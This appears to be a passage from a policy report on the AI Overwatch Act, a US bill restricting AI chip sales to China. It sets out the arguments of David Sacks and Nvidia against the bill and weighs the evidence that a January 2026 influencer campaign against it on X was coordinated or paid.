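Rick Crawford of Arkansas, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to "starve China of the compute they need to compete." Keith Self of Texas said the chips should stay in the United States, although the bill is partly meant to speed up chip exports to allies. Senator Jim Banks, who introduced the Senate version in April 2026, appeared beside Mast in June and urged Trump to draw a red line in his talks with China: "Never send them our high-end chips, if any chips at all."

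Democrats also tended to want more than review. Gregory Meeks, who had wanted the H200 banned too, valued the bill's safeguards because they would delay sales. Elizabeth Warren, the leading Democratic sponsor in the Senate, made an economic argument in the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), saying that China uses the technology America exports, copies it and then drives American companies out of business. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada was closer to Mast, saying that AI tools and chips could do as much damage as conventional weapons.

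People who want a ban have good reason to support Mast's bill anyway. It would ban Blackwell sales outright, and its freeze and certifications might prevent many H200 sales without a vote in Congress. The bill's supporters could therefore agree on the text while disagreeing about whether any H200 should ever reach China.

Outside groups added their own arguments. The main one in FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) was that American companies should not have to wait behind Chinese customers for scarce chips. The group's later *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) endorsed both the notice procedure and the Blackwell ban. FDD Action's support is not independent of Pottinger's, because he chairs the China program at its sister organization and the group quotes his testimony. American Compass stressed the danger of giving up a national advantage for short-term profit.

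Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a technology advocacy group led by Brad Carson, liked that the bill combined oversight of sales to China with faster exports to allies. Before the vote, it sent Republicans on the committee a fact sheet answering criticisms of the bill. ARI later argued that Congress should also pass the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. The group evidently thought license review would not be enough, since smugglers do not apply for licenses.

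### Which supporters stand to gain

Mast's committee called its outside supporters "industry groups," which is misleading. FDD Action, American Compass and ARI are policy and advocacy organizations that do not sell chips or cloud services. The committee's January list also included Exiger, which sells supply-chain risk software and might gain business from stricter checks on buyers.

Microsoft has a much larger commercial interest, but its known support was for the earlier GAIN AI Act, and the committee did not name it among the supporters of Mast's bill. Amazon also backed the GAIN AI Act, a rare public split between Nvidia and two of its largest customers, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill*. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* noted that the act would have given both companies priority access to chips.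 Microsoft could still benefit from Mast's bill because it would protect American chip supply and ease the rules for sending chips to the company's own data centers abroad.

Anthropic also backed the GAIN AI Act, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, strongly opposes chip sales to China on security grounds. The company competes with Chinese AI developers that would benefit from American chips. Khawam notes that AI developers and chipmakers therefore have opposite commercial interests. Nvidia's stake is more direct. Khawam estimates that the ban on newer chips would close off a market worth tens of billions of dollars.

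## Sacks's and Nvidia's case against the bill

Sacks and Nvidia both wanted American companies to sell AI chips in China, and both thought that bans helped Huawei. But Sacks favored selling older chips, under a policy the president could change at any time, while Nvidia wanted to sell the most competitive chips it could, with the Commerce Department as the only authority. Jensen Huang was still running Nvidia in January 2026, but Combs (2026) reported in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* that he had resigned by mid-November.

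### What Sacks called "Correct"

Sacks's best-known comment on the AI Overwatch Act is a single word. On the evening of January 15, he reposted an attack on the bill by Wall Street Mav, an X account with about 1.7 million followers, and added "Correct." Much of the post appears in Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, and Reuters described a further passage about Anthropic. Wall Street Mav made five claims:

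- The purpose of the bill was to take away Trump's authority as commander in chief and undermine his America First strategy.
- It would limit his power over chip exports.
- It would make it harder for him to position the United States well against China.
- "Never Trumpers" (conservatives who reject Trump) and former Obama and Biden staff were orchestrating it.
- Anthropic's Dario Amodei had hired former Biden staff to push the issue.

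The claim about Trump's power over exports is largely right. The December text, the only version at that point, would have canceled existing licenses, frozen new ones for a time and then let Congress review each sale. But Wall Street Mav misstated the point by writing that the bill would limit the president's ability to "restrict AI chip export controls." The bill mainly limits approvals, and a president could still refuse every license.

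The claims about who was behind the bill are much weaker. Wall Street Mav acknowledged that Mast had sponsored it, and Roll Call counted 15 other Republicans as cosponsors. Jon Finer, a former Biden official, had argued for tight controls at Mast's hearing the day before, but that does not show that he organized the bill. Anthropic declined to comment on the claim about its hiring.

Sacks did not say which of these claims he meant. Model Republic thought he might have been endorsing the general argument about presidential authority. That is the most likely reading, because he had fought an earlier attempt by Congress to limit chip sales, the GAIN AI Act. He led the effort to keep it out of the defense bill, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), and the White House's legislative affairs office later backed him. But he did not distance himself from the rest of the post, and his spokesperson did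 not respond to Reuters, so his endorsement lent some official weight to a misleading account of where the bill came from.

It is also unclear how far Sacks spoke for the administration. The White House did not respond to Reuters either, and Mast said officials had given technical help with the rewritten text that his committee adopted six days later. That text added the ban on Blackwell sales, so Sacks cannot have been reacting to the ban when he wrote "Correct."

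### Why Sacks wanted China to buy American chips

Sacks had set out his wider case in speeches and interviews in 2025, mostly before Mast introduced the bill. He rejected the idea that he was soft on Beijing. "I consider myself to be a China hawk," he said in an October interview, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025). His argument has four premises:

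1. The United States wins the AI race if most of the world uses American technology.
2. Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips will buy Huawei's, which helps Huawei improve.
3. Older American chips add little to what Huawei can already offer.
4. Chinese developers who build on American chips will continue to need them, which gives the United States leverage.

Sacks concluded that the United States should sell China older chips and withhold the best ones. By the committee vote in January, Axios was summarizing the case for exports in similar terms.

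The case against the bill depends heavily on its premise about market share. In a June 2025 speech, reported by CIO Dive, Sacks said he wanted the American "technology stack" to become the standard. If Huawei had 80 percent of the world market in five years, he said, "that means we lost." Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, defined the stack as chips, models and applications. "The metric is market share," Krishnan said, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He suggested measuring it by the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, that each country's systems process, though this would be hard to count.

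Mast worries about what China's military could do with more computing power, so he sees a sale to a Chinese AI company as a loss even if it takes business from Huawei, while Sacks can see the same sale as a gain. They could agree on how many chips China would buy and what it would do with them, and still disagree about whether to sell.

Sacks is concerned that a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia may order from Huawei instead, and that the money will help pay for Huawei's next chip. Khawam describes the argument as also covering Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker. When the administration allowed H20 sales to resume in July 2025, Sacks said the sales would take some of this business away from Huawei, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025).

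In September, Sacks cited two events in one week as evidence that Washington should update its controls. Huawei had announced a new AI chip, and Beijing had ordered Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia chips (Benzinga, *White House AI Czar David Sacks Warns Washington Must Let US Chipmakers*, 2025). But Beijing's order also counts against his argument, because lifting an American ban may not open the market if the Chinese government will keep Nvidia out to help Huawei.

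Sacks never argued for selling China every chip. *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025) reports that he called the H20 a "deprecated chip" in a July interview. In December he described the much more powerful H200 as "lagging." Nvidia introduced the H200 in 2023, and the administration justified the sale partly by saying that the chip was 18 months behind the company's latest products, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*.

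Officials also judged that Huawei could already offer comparable computing power. Its Cloud Matrix 384 system links hundreds of processors to make up for the weaker performance of each one. If a Chinese company can buy that system, the H200 gives it less of an advantage. However, this comparison leaves out how many systems Huawei can produce, and Pottinger and other critics of the sales think quantity is China's main problem.

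The argument about leverage depends on how hard it is to switch chips. Developers write and tune their software for particular chips, and moving it to another maker's chips takes time and money. The more Chinese companies invest in software for American chips, the more a cutoff would hurt them. Sacks also thought the United States could track the chips it exported. In June 2025 he said it was easy to check where they were because they sat in server racks that were eight feet tall and weighed two tons (Alper, 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*).

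Leverage is harder to use than this suggests, however. It depends on the possibility that the United States might cut off the chips, which discourages Chinese companies from relying on them in the first place. Khawam notes that Beijing is reluctant to depend on a supply that Washington has shown it is willing to use as a weapon. Sacks can answer that even if China never becomes dependent, every sale Nvidia makes still takes money from Huawei. That benefit is smaller, but it does not require China to trust the United States.

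By December 2025, Sacks doubted that the plan was working. Four days after Trump approved the H200 sales, Sacks said that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted "semiconductor independence," according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). He said the plan had been to take market share from Huawei, but that the Chinese government had "figured that out." He still defended the decision to offer the H200. If China refuses the chips, offering them does little harm, but Mast's bill would also do less damage to American sales than its opponents feared.

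### The president's freedom to bargain

The post that Sacks endorsed also argued that a president who can offer or withhold chips can trade them for concessions from China, and can tighten or relax the terms as talks proceed. Trump treated the H200 partly as a bargaining tool. When he announced the sales on December 8, he wrote that President Xi Jinping had responded positively. If Mast's bill had been in force, Trump could have promised only to start a process that Congress might stop.

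Other opponents of limits made this argument more clearly than Sacks did. During the fight over the GAIN AI Act, the administration worried that Congress's restrictions would conflict with recent chip deals with China, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). A columnist for the conservative website Townhall (2026) praised the January export rule for letting the president "weigh risks in real time" and said Mast's bill would remove that flexibility.

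The White House ally told Axios that the bill would hand foreign policy to Congress. That exaggerated what a hostile majority could do, since Trump could veto any resolution blocking a sale. Khawam expects the notice procedure to work mainly by making the administration use up political capital on each controversial sale. That would be a real burden for a president in the middle of a negotiation, but it would still leave most decisions with him.

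Other parts of the bill would limit the president much more. Canceling licenses would undo sales he had already approved, and the freeze would prevent him from offering new sales until his administration finished its strategy. Under the rewritten text, he also could not offer Blackwell chips for at least two years. Sacks did not want to sell China the best chips, but a president might still want the option, or want China to think he had it. Finer would see these limits as an advantage, since he had warned against trading away chip controls.

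Trump's deals made this argument harder for Republicans to resist. Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025) reported that Republicans were struggling in September 2025 to defend their own chip bills without undermining the White House. Mast and his Republican cosponsors were therefore taking a political risk by trying to limit sales that the president himself had approved.

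### Nvidia's objections

Huang objected in January that the bill would give a second part of the government a role that belonged to the Commerce Department. He said the department had the job "for good reason," according to a Punchbowl News report quoted by Model Republic. He added, "One source in the government to enforce laws I think is plenty."

Taken literally, this misdescribes the bill, which would leave licensing and enforcement with Commerce.

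Huang has a better point if he means that a company needs one final answer. Under the bill, Nvidia could satisfy Commerce's requirements and still have to wait 30 days, or 60 in summer, to learn whether Congress would object. Meanwhile, it would have to decide whether to hold the chips for the Chinese customer or sell them elsewhere. Khawam agrees that the procedure would add delay and uncertainty for Nvidia and its competitor AMD.

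The argument about delay had already come up in the debate over the GAIN AI Act. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute, says extra paperwork and review could slow deliveries to American as well as foreign customers. That act would have applied a different test, but Mast's bill also requires Commerce to analyze how each sale would affect supplies for American buyers.

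In a public statement on the January dispute, Nvidia spokesperson John Rizzo told Axios that the administration's critics were "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors on U.S. entity lists." Companies on these lists, such as Huawei, generally need a license to receive American technology. Rizzo said America should want its companies to compete for "vetted and approved commercial business," and that this would support American jobs.

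Rizzo referred to vetted business, which let him avoid defending sales to any buyer in China. He relied on the government's checks to answer the security concern, but Mast's side doubts that those checks are good enough. Rizzo did not explain why an extra review by Congress would prevent vetted sales. Huawei would benefit if the bill stopped the sales altogether, but much less if it only delayed them by a month.

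Nvidia had made a broader complaint in December, while it was waiting for H200 licenses. In a statement quoted by Transport Topics, it blamed "three years of overbroad export controls" for helping foreign competitors and costing American taxpayers billions of dollars. It gave no calculation for the cost to taxpayers. Sacks also thought strict controls had helped a foreign competitor, Huawei.

Huang did not oppose all export controls. Before meeting senators on December 3, he told reporters that American companies should have "the best and the most and first," according to Fortune. This sounds close to the purpose of the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia lobbied against. Nvidia said such a law was unnecessary because the company never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had also said in July 2025 that the country had enough chips for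 the next couple of years, as CSIS noted.

Huang said that restrictions had not slowed China's progress in AI. He wanted to sell China the most competitive chips possible and said Nvidia could not offer degraded ones because "they won't accept that." China's reluctance to buy the H20 gave him some support, but his argument is a problem for Sacks's plan. If China accepts only chips close to the best, the United States cannot win many customers there with chips that are well behind.

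### What the bill could cost Nvidia

By December 2025 Nvidia had removed the Chinese data-center market from its forecasts. Any sales there would therefore come on top of what it had told investors to expect. Two estimates give an idea of how large those sales might be, both reported by Transport Topics:

| Estimate | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| China's data-center chip market in 2025 | Huang | $50 billion |
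| Nvidia's annual H200 revenue in China, if China accepts the chip | Bloomberg Intelligence | $10 billion |

The $10 billion is the better estimate of what Nvidia could lose soon after the bill became law, because the bill would cancel its H200 licenses and make new ones hard to get. The federal government would also lose tariff revenue. The 25 percent tariff on the full $10 billion would bring in $2.5 billion a year, although the value declared at import could be lower than the final sale price.

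Huang's $50 billion is the whole market Nvidia hoped to win back, so it overstates what the bill alone would take away. To reach that figure, Nvidia would have to sell many more chips or more advanced ones, and the administration already barred Blackwell sales. The bill would make that ban much harder to reverse. It would also keep most of Nvidia's future data-center chips out of China, so the cost to the company would probably grow as the H200 became outdated.

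Nvidia had already learned from the sudden H20 restriction of April 2025 that leaving decisions to the executive branch could be expensive. A fixed law would protect the company from such surprises, but Mast's bill would do so partly by closing the market. Nvidia could reasonably prefer an administration that might change its mind, especially after it began approving sales.

### The Republicans who did not vote yes

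Three Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee did not vote for the bill on January 21. Only one of them, Darrell Issa, gave his reasons at the meeting. Issa, who voted "present," said the bill "begins to put us into the position of being a regulator" and that "Congress is not a good regulator," according to Roll Call. He wanted Mast to revise the bill with the administration's help.

Issa's complaint is closer to Huang's than to Sacks's. He was worried that Congress would do the job badly and slow down manufacturers, and both problems would exist under any president. He suggested moving congressional review to the start of the licensing process, not eliminating it. Nvidia would then have an answer before it committed chips to a Chinese buyer.

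Rich McCormick of Georgia and Andy Barr of Kentucky voted no without explaining why at the meeting. McCormick had discussed chip exports at length two months earlier, at an event transcribed in the Hudson Institute's *Congressman Rich McCormick on Securing American AI Leadership* (2025). Because he spoke before Mast introduced the bill, his remarks only suggest a possible reason for his vote.

McCormick wanted American chips to be the "industry standard" around the world. He said people who get used to an iPhone or a Galaxy phone tend to stick with it, and they might do the same with Chinese technology even if it was worse. He had written to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick against the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which limited chip exports to much of the world. He called Banks's later proposal "the Diffusion Act 2.0." He said he had discussed the issue with Huang the week before.

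McCormick was also less worried about China copying American technology than Pottinger, who expected China to use imported chips to catch up. McCormick argued that the Soviet Union fell behind in microprocessors once it began copying American ones, because a country that copies is always following someone else. But he was talking about what he called "basic" chips, and he said the United States should protect technology that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. He did not say whether he considered the H200 a basic chip or one that should be protected.

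### How an official's reasons differ from a seller's

Sacks and Nvidia agreed that the Chinese market mattered, that strict controls had helped Huawei, and that Congress should not add to them. They differed most obviously over which chips China should get. Sacks wanted China to have chips good enough to take sales from Huawei but behind the best American ones. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, in an article republished by Transport Topics, that Nvidia had pushed to sell China a version of Blackwell and that some officials saw the H200 as a compromise.

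They also disagreed about who should have final authority over sales. Sacks's argument protects the president's freedom to approve sales or stop them, as Trump did with the H20 in April 2025. Huang defended Commerce's role and wanted to deal with one authority. These positions coincided in January 2026 because Trump and Commerce both favored H200 sales. If Trump had banned the chip again, Sacks's argument would have supported his right to do so, but Nvidia would have lost the business.

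When the administration allowed the sales, it did not give Nvidia everything it wanted. Lutnick told Congress in February that the company "must live with" detailed licensing terms, Khawam reports. An official who wants American chips to dominate can accept conditions that reduce the profit on some sales or prevent them. Nvidia has a financial reason to want as few conditions as possible, though it also needs to keep the government's trust to get licenses.

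Nvidia's arguments could be right despite its financial interest, and Sacks made several of them as a public official. But the two should respond differently to new evidence. If American chips turned out to be helping Huawei catch up or helping China's military gain on the United States, Sacks would have reason to stop supporting the sales because they would have failed by his own standard, while Nvidia would still earn money from each chip it sold.

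## The social media campaign against the bill

Twelve conservative accounts published at least 13 posts on X attacking the AI Overwatch Act within about 27 hours, starting on the morning of January 15, 2026. One was the post that Sacks called "Correct". Several used nearly the same sentences, and two misspelled the bill's name in the same way. Tyler Johnston collected the posts in a study that Model Republic published on January 17, and asked whether someone had paid for them.

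The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog for AI companies, publishes Model Republic. The group takes no position on the bill but criticizes the industry, so its interpretation calls for some caution. The underlying evidence is a set of timestamped public posts.

### Who posted, and when

Here are the posts in order, with the follower counts that Model Republic gave:

| Time (Eastern) | Account | Followers | Main claim |
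|---|---|---|---|
| Thu. 10:49 a.m. | Brad Parscale | 725,000 | Democrats are lying to House Republicans about a "Trojan horse" |
| Thu. 10:55 a.m. | Peter St Onge | 290,000 | Power would pass to Congress, where lobbyists make the rules |
| Thu. 2:35 p.m. | Joey Mannarino | 658,000 | Democrats want to tie Trump's hands |
| Thu. 3:37 p.m. | Eyal Yakoby | 251,000 | The bill is a "power grab" by Congress |
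| Thu. 4:09 p.m. | Ryan Fournier | 1.2 million | Democrats and the "Deep State" are misleading House Republicans |
| Thu. 5:26 p.m. | Angel Kaay Lo | 16,000 | Even some Republicans have fallen for the bill |
| Thu. 5:30 p.m. | Not Jerome Powell | 712,000 | Democrats and the "Deep State" are lying to House Republicans |
| Thu. 6:16 p.m. | Gentry Gevers | 16,000 | Trump would lose his leverage over China |
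| Thu. 6:20 p.m. | Wall Street Mav | 1.7 million | Never Trumpers and former Obama and Biden staff are behind it |
| Thu. 6:52 p.m. | Fight With Memes | 225,000 | "Degenerate Democrats" sponsor the bill |
| Thu. 8:37 p.m. | Laura Loomer | 1.8 million | The bill is "pro-China sabotage" |
| Fri. 11:53 a.m. | Defiant L's | 1.6 million | The bill hands foreign policy to Congress |
| Fri. 2:15 p.m. | Eyal Yakoby | 251,000 | Never Trumpers and former officials are behind it |

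Parscale once managed Trump's campaign, and Loomer is a far-right activist known for her loyalty to him. The 12 accounts had about 9.2 million followers in total, but many people probably follow more than one of them, and a follower may not see a given post.

Eleven of the accounts posted within ten hours on Thursday. Three times that day, two of them posted no more than six minutes apart. If the posts had been randomly timed over those hours, we would expect about one gap that short. This is only weak evidence of a schedule, because people tend to use X at the same times of day.

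The date is easier to explain, because the H200 rule, the chip tariff and Mast's hearing had all come in the two days before. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) had also reported on January 9 that the committee hoped to vote on the bill later that month. Both a commentator with a sincere interest in chips and someone organizing a campaign to stop the bill had good reason to write about it that week.

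### What the accounts had in common

Model Republic counted how many accounts made each point:

- Eight wrote of winning, losing or dominating the AI race, or something similar.
- Seven wrote that the bill would "strip" Trump of power or control.
- Five described it as handing control to Congress or to Democrats.
- Four invoked his authority as commander in chief.
- Four warned of a veto for Congress or Democrats, and three named Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader.
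- Three blamed Never Trumpers and former Obama or Biden officials.
- Three referred to Trump's "constitutionally mandated authority."
- Two used the exact phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners."
- Two wrote "Al," with a lowercase L, where they meant "AI."

Some of these similarities mean little. Talk of an AI race is common in Washington, and Mast's own hearing had "AI Arms Race" in its title. The count also includes some loose matches. In the passages that Model Republic quotes, only one account uses the phrase "constitutionally mandated authority," while two others use "constitutional authority," a common phrase.

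But the list leaves out some of the closest matches. Not Jerome Powell and Wall Street Mav posted 50 minutes apart, and each began a sentence with "The AI Overwatch Act is being proposed to" before saying the bill would take away Trump's authority as commander in chief. Parscale and Not Jerome Powell both wrote that "House Republicans are being lied to." Yakoby's Friday post reads like a more formal rewording of Wall Street Mav's text. It makes three of the same points in the same order: the bill attacks the commander in chief's authority, it makes it harder to position the United States against China, and Never Trumpers and former officials are behind it.

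The best evidence that the posts shared a source is a typo. Mannarino and Not Jerome Powell both wrote "Al Overwatch Act," with a lowercase L instead of a capital I. The two letters look the same in many typefaces, so a reader would probably not notice the mistake, but two people typing the name are unlikely to both make it on the same afternoon. Copying and pasting doesn't change the letter, which suggests that the mistake was already in a text that both accounts used.

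The account Not Jerome Powell posted three hours after Mannarino and could have copied the name from him. But its post also shared phrases with Parscale's and Fournier's, so the account's owner would have had to piece it together from at least three earlier posts. A shared document would explain the overlap more simply.

It is therefore very unlikely that all 12 accounts reached their opinions and wording independently, though one or two might have. Fight With Memes wrote that moving oversight to Congress "would be fine" if Congress were any good, which someone drafting an attack on the bill would be unlikely to suggest. St Onge's complaint about lobbyists also has little in common with the talk of Democrats and the Deep State, though he posted only six minutes after Parscale.

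The wording doesn't show whether the influencers were paid. A public relations firm might send them suggested points, but so might a political operative who pays nobody. Model Republic acknowledged that the points could have spread through a "close-knit ideological community." The White House ally's similar complaint to Axios slightly supports this, because people close to the administration were evidently making the same case, and influencers who admire Trump might repeat it for free.

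### The links to Influenceable

Model Republic suspected payment mainly because of some of the accounts' earlier activity. Six of the accounts appeared to be linked to campaigns by a company called Influenceable. According to The Texas Tribune (2023), Influenceable recruits young conservatives to promote political causes and films without disclosing the business relationship. In June 2023 it sponsored a gathering in Fort Worth for about a dozen influencers, who later promoted *Sound of Freedom*, a film about human trafficking, and then defended Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, who had been impeached.

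Influenceable was named again in March 2025, when a group of conservatives posted nearly identical criticisms of a plan to stop people from buying soda with food stamps. The journalist Nick Sortor revealed that the firm had been paying $1,000 or more per post and supplying talking points and pictures of Trump drinking Diet Coke. Model Republic suspected a very similar arrangement in January 2026.

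The six accounts' links to the firm vary a great deal in strength:

- **Parscale** had a business connection. His company, Campaign Nucleus, is a partner of Influenceable, and he had spoken at its events.
- **Wall Street Mav and Defiant L's** had promoted *Homestead*, a film that Influenceable marketed, and disclosed that they were doing so as part of a paid partnership.
- **Gevers** had promoted *Sound of Freedom* and defended Paxton with the same hashtag as other accounts in the network.
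- **Fournier and Loomer** had also defended Paxton and promoted films that were among the firm's clients.

The evidence on Fournier and Loomer is weak, because plenty of conservatives liked those films and supported Paxton without being paid. The disclosures by Wall Street Mav and Defiant L's show that both accounts accept money for posts and have sometimes labeled paid work. Neither account labeled its posts about the bill as paid. That might mean nobody paid them, or only that they disclose payment for posts about films but not about politics.

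The two accounts with the typo, Mannarino and Not Jerome Powell, are not among the six. The best evidence of copying therefore concerns different people from the best evidence of paid work. Fournier connects the two groups to some extent, since he and Not Jerome Powell both wrote of Democrats' "Deep State partners."

Model Republic said it did not know whether Influenceable, another organization, or no one had organized the posts. Techdirt went further, although it had no new evidence and did not know who was paying. Its article *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations* said that lobbying firms "appear to have leveraged" the influencers. Johnston himself wrote in February that the January evidence had pointed to a paid operation, "likely Influenceable," a stronger claim than the study had made.

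Loomer has strongly denied being paid for her social media posts, though her denial was general, and Model Republic noted a Wall Street Journal report that she had received funding from entities with aligned political interests. Influenceable, Nvidia and the nine accounts that Model Republic could reach did not respond to its questions. Model Republic asked on a Friday night and published the next day, so the lack of response means little. Nvidia also did not respond to the Daily Caller News Foundation, which found no direct evidence of payment, or to Reuters a few days later. The company had publicly defended chip sales in a statement to Axios.

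Paid political posts are common enough to make the suspicion reasonable. NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) reports that 35 percent of the influencers in a sting operation agreed to promote congressional candidates without disclosing the payment. According to Political Wire's *Political Influencers Caught in Sting* (2026), NewsGuard invented a consulting firm that offered 60 influencers up to $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video if they kept the payment secret. Twenty-one expressed interest without objecting to the secrecy, and five declined. The test involved candidates rather than bills, and some interested influencers might not have made a video, so the 35 percent figure does not give the probability that any of the January accounts took money.

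### What has come out since January

In February, a similar set of posts attacked Florida House Bill 1007, which would regulate large data centers. In *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, Johnston found seven posts by five accounts, again within about 27 hours, ending the night before a committee hearing. All seven warned of higher costs for families and called for the bill's defeat, and six said it would destroy jobs. Two had almost the same structure and ended with the same two emojis.

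Only Fournier took part in both campaigns. He and three others in the Florida group had promoted *Sound of Freedom* in July 2023. National influencers probably would not all have posted about a state data center bill on the same two days unless someone had asked them to, so the Florida posts make organized campaigns of this kind look more common. They are weaker evidence that Nvidia was involved, since developers, utilities and cloud companies also had an interest in the bill.

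Johnston also reported that Gevers had recruited for Influenceable. This is a much closer link than a shared hashtag, and it means at least one person in the January group knew how to organize paid posts. Johnston still called it "not a smoking gun," because influencers may work for several firms and sometimes post without pay.

In November, Philip Dowdell found in Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid through a different company, the marketing firm Urban Legend, to promote articles that mostly favored the AI industry. The campaigns had been running for over a year. Several helped Nvidia, including one for an article that praised Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China.

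Dowdell had better evidence than the January study because he could follow links instead of comparing phrases. Urban Legend pays creators for clicks and other responses, so it needs to know whose link a reader used. Each link goes through a tracking address, which contains a code for the influencer and the campaign, before opening the article. Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with these links, most of them unrelated to AI, and at least two dozen AI campaigns. The article on the H200 had a tracking link within two and a half hours of publication. Urban Legend declined to comment.

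Some of the campaigns had ties to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to Sacks that does not disclose its donors. Those ties included promoting articles by the group's senior policy adviser. One post labeled as an advertisement named Build American AI, a similar group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Build American AI had also paid family influencers on Instagram in the spring. According to a WIRED report quoted by Tech Oversight (2026), two of them labeled their videos as ads without saying who had paid for them.

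These findings make it more likely that someone paid for at least some of the January posts, because influencers were probably taking money to defend the H200 sales during the same period, mostly without disclosing it. But the findings also weaken the case against Influenceable, because a second firm was doing the same kind of work on the same subject. Model Republic had identified the January posts by their similar wording, which does not show which firm, if any, supplied it. No public invoice, contract or admission ties those posts to a client.

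Johnston described a separate operation in Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, also from November. He found more than 400 apparently fake accounts on X, Bluesky and Reddit that had sided with Nvidia on chip exports since November 2025. They posed as ordinary Americans, such as a nurse's aide or a day trader, and their targets included Republicans on Mast's committee. Johnston traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. Nvidia told The Midas Project that it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried and failed to identify their source.

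Those accounts differ from the ones in January, most of which had large followings of their own. The network proves that somebody was running a covert campaign that favored Nvidia when the influencers attacked the bill, but not that the same people arranged both or that Nvidia arranged either.

Loomer's later conduct gives reason to doubt that she speaks for the company. In 2026 she sent the White House and the Pentagon a report on Huang's planned role at a Chinese university, which she called a "massive scandal," according to NDTV's *Laura Loomer vs Jensen Huang Controversy*. Huang resigned in November after reports of an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China, although the Justice Department said it had not determined whether she was a spy. Trump helped him return 11 days later. *Laura Loomer Breaks With Trump Over Nvidia CEO Rescue* (Gilmour, 2026) reported that Loomer said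 his reinstatement would "blow back on our national security." Someone with a lasting arrangement with Nvidia would hardly say that. She could still have used talking points in January without knowing, or caring, who had written them.

### What the posts got wrong

Mast and all his cosponsors were Republicans, but several accounts presented the bill as the work of Democrats. Mannarino wrote that Democrats were trying to force it through the House, and Fight With Memes wrote that a long list of them had sponsored it. Democrats voted for the bill in committee the week after these posts, and Elizabeth Warren cosponsored the Senate version in April.

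Loomer made the more careful claim that the bill's support "in the media" came largely from Never Trumpers, former Biden staff and Democratic AI executives such as Dario Amodei. Amodei and Jon Finer, who served under Biden, did want tight controls, but she left out the conservative groups behind the bill, including American Compass, whose chief economist called the bill an example of "America First policy." Model Republic also erred, or at least went beyond the committee's list of supporters, when it wrote that Microsoft had endorsed the bill.

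The claim that the bill would help China is harder to defend, because the bill would let Congress block licenses but not grant them. Loomer warned that Jeffries could "greenlight" chip sales, and Gevers wrote that China could get the best chips by buying members of Congress. Even if China did buy them, Congress could only let through sales the administration had already approved.

Loomer also wrote that Trump was "aggressively blocking" China's access to these chips, according to The Hill. That was true of Blackwell, but the administration had relaxed its policy on the H200 two days earlier. Her followers could easily have concluded that defeating the bill would keep American chips out of China, when the bill would have canceled licenses for selling them there. The campaign may have relied so heavily on Trump's authority because few of his supporters were asking for more chip sales to China,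 but many would object to Democrats taking power from him.

### How Mast and Davidson replied

Mast replied to Loomer that hers "isn't a serious argument" and called it "NVIDIA's lobbying talking points to sell chips to China." Her argument did resemble Nvidia's, since she and Huang both objected to giving Congress a role. However, Huang wanted to sell chips to China, while Loomer said she was trying to prevent it.

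On January 17, after Model Republic's study appeared, Mast went further and accused Huang and his "paid minions" of fighting to sell millions of advanced chips to Chinese military companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. He addressed Huang through Nvidia's account because Huang was not on X. Mast stated as fact that people had been paid, but the study had only raised the possibility. "Millions" was also too high for the H200 under the January rule, if Khawam's estimated maximum of nearly 900,000 is right.

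In another post that day, Mast told the influencers they should be embarrassed because they had all made "the same spelling error," although Model Republic had found it in only two posts. He then called Nvidia a "woke DEI company" and claimed it was the biggest financial supporter of Ilhan Omar, a Minnesota Democrat. None of this concerned chip exports. Like the influencers, he was trying to discredit his opponents among Republicans by linking them to Democrats.

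At the committee vote on January 21, Warren Davidson blamed "influencers at the behest of foreign governments and corporate lobbyists" for spreading lies and half-truths, Axios reported. He also rejected, correctly, the charge that the bill was "pro China." Axios reported no evidence from him about who was behind the influencers. The fake accounts that Johnston later uncovered are some evidence of foreign involvement, but Johnston traced them to a commercial operation with various clients and did not show that any government had ordered the posts about chips.

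### Whether the campaign worked

There is little sign that the campaign worked, although Techdirt thought campaigns like it were "generally quite effective." The committee was already planning its vote when the posts appeared, held it on schedule and approved the bill 42 to 2. Darrell Issa voted "present," but for reasons that had little to do with Trump's authority. In its first vote after the posts against it, the Florida bill also passed a committee, 24 to 1.

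The campaign may even have helped Mast. One unnamed source told Reuters that the bill's odds of passage had risen after the "coordinated media campaign." The source may have been a supporter of the bill, but the claim is plausible because the bill had received little public attention since December, and the posts let Mast present himself as standing up to a powerful company. They also prompted supporters to organize, as Americans for Responsible Innovation did with its fact sheet.

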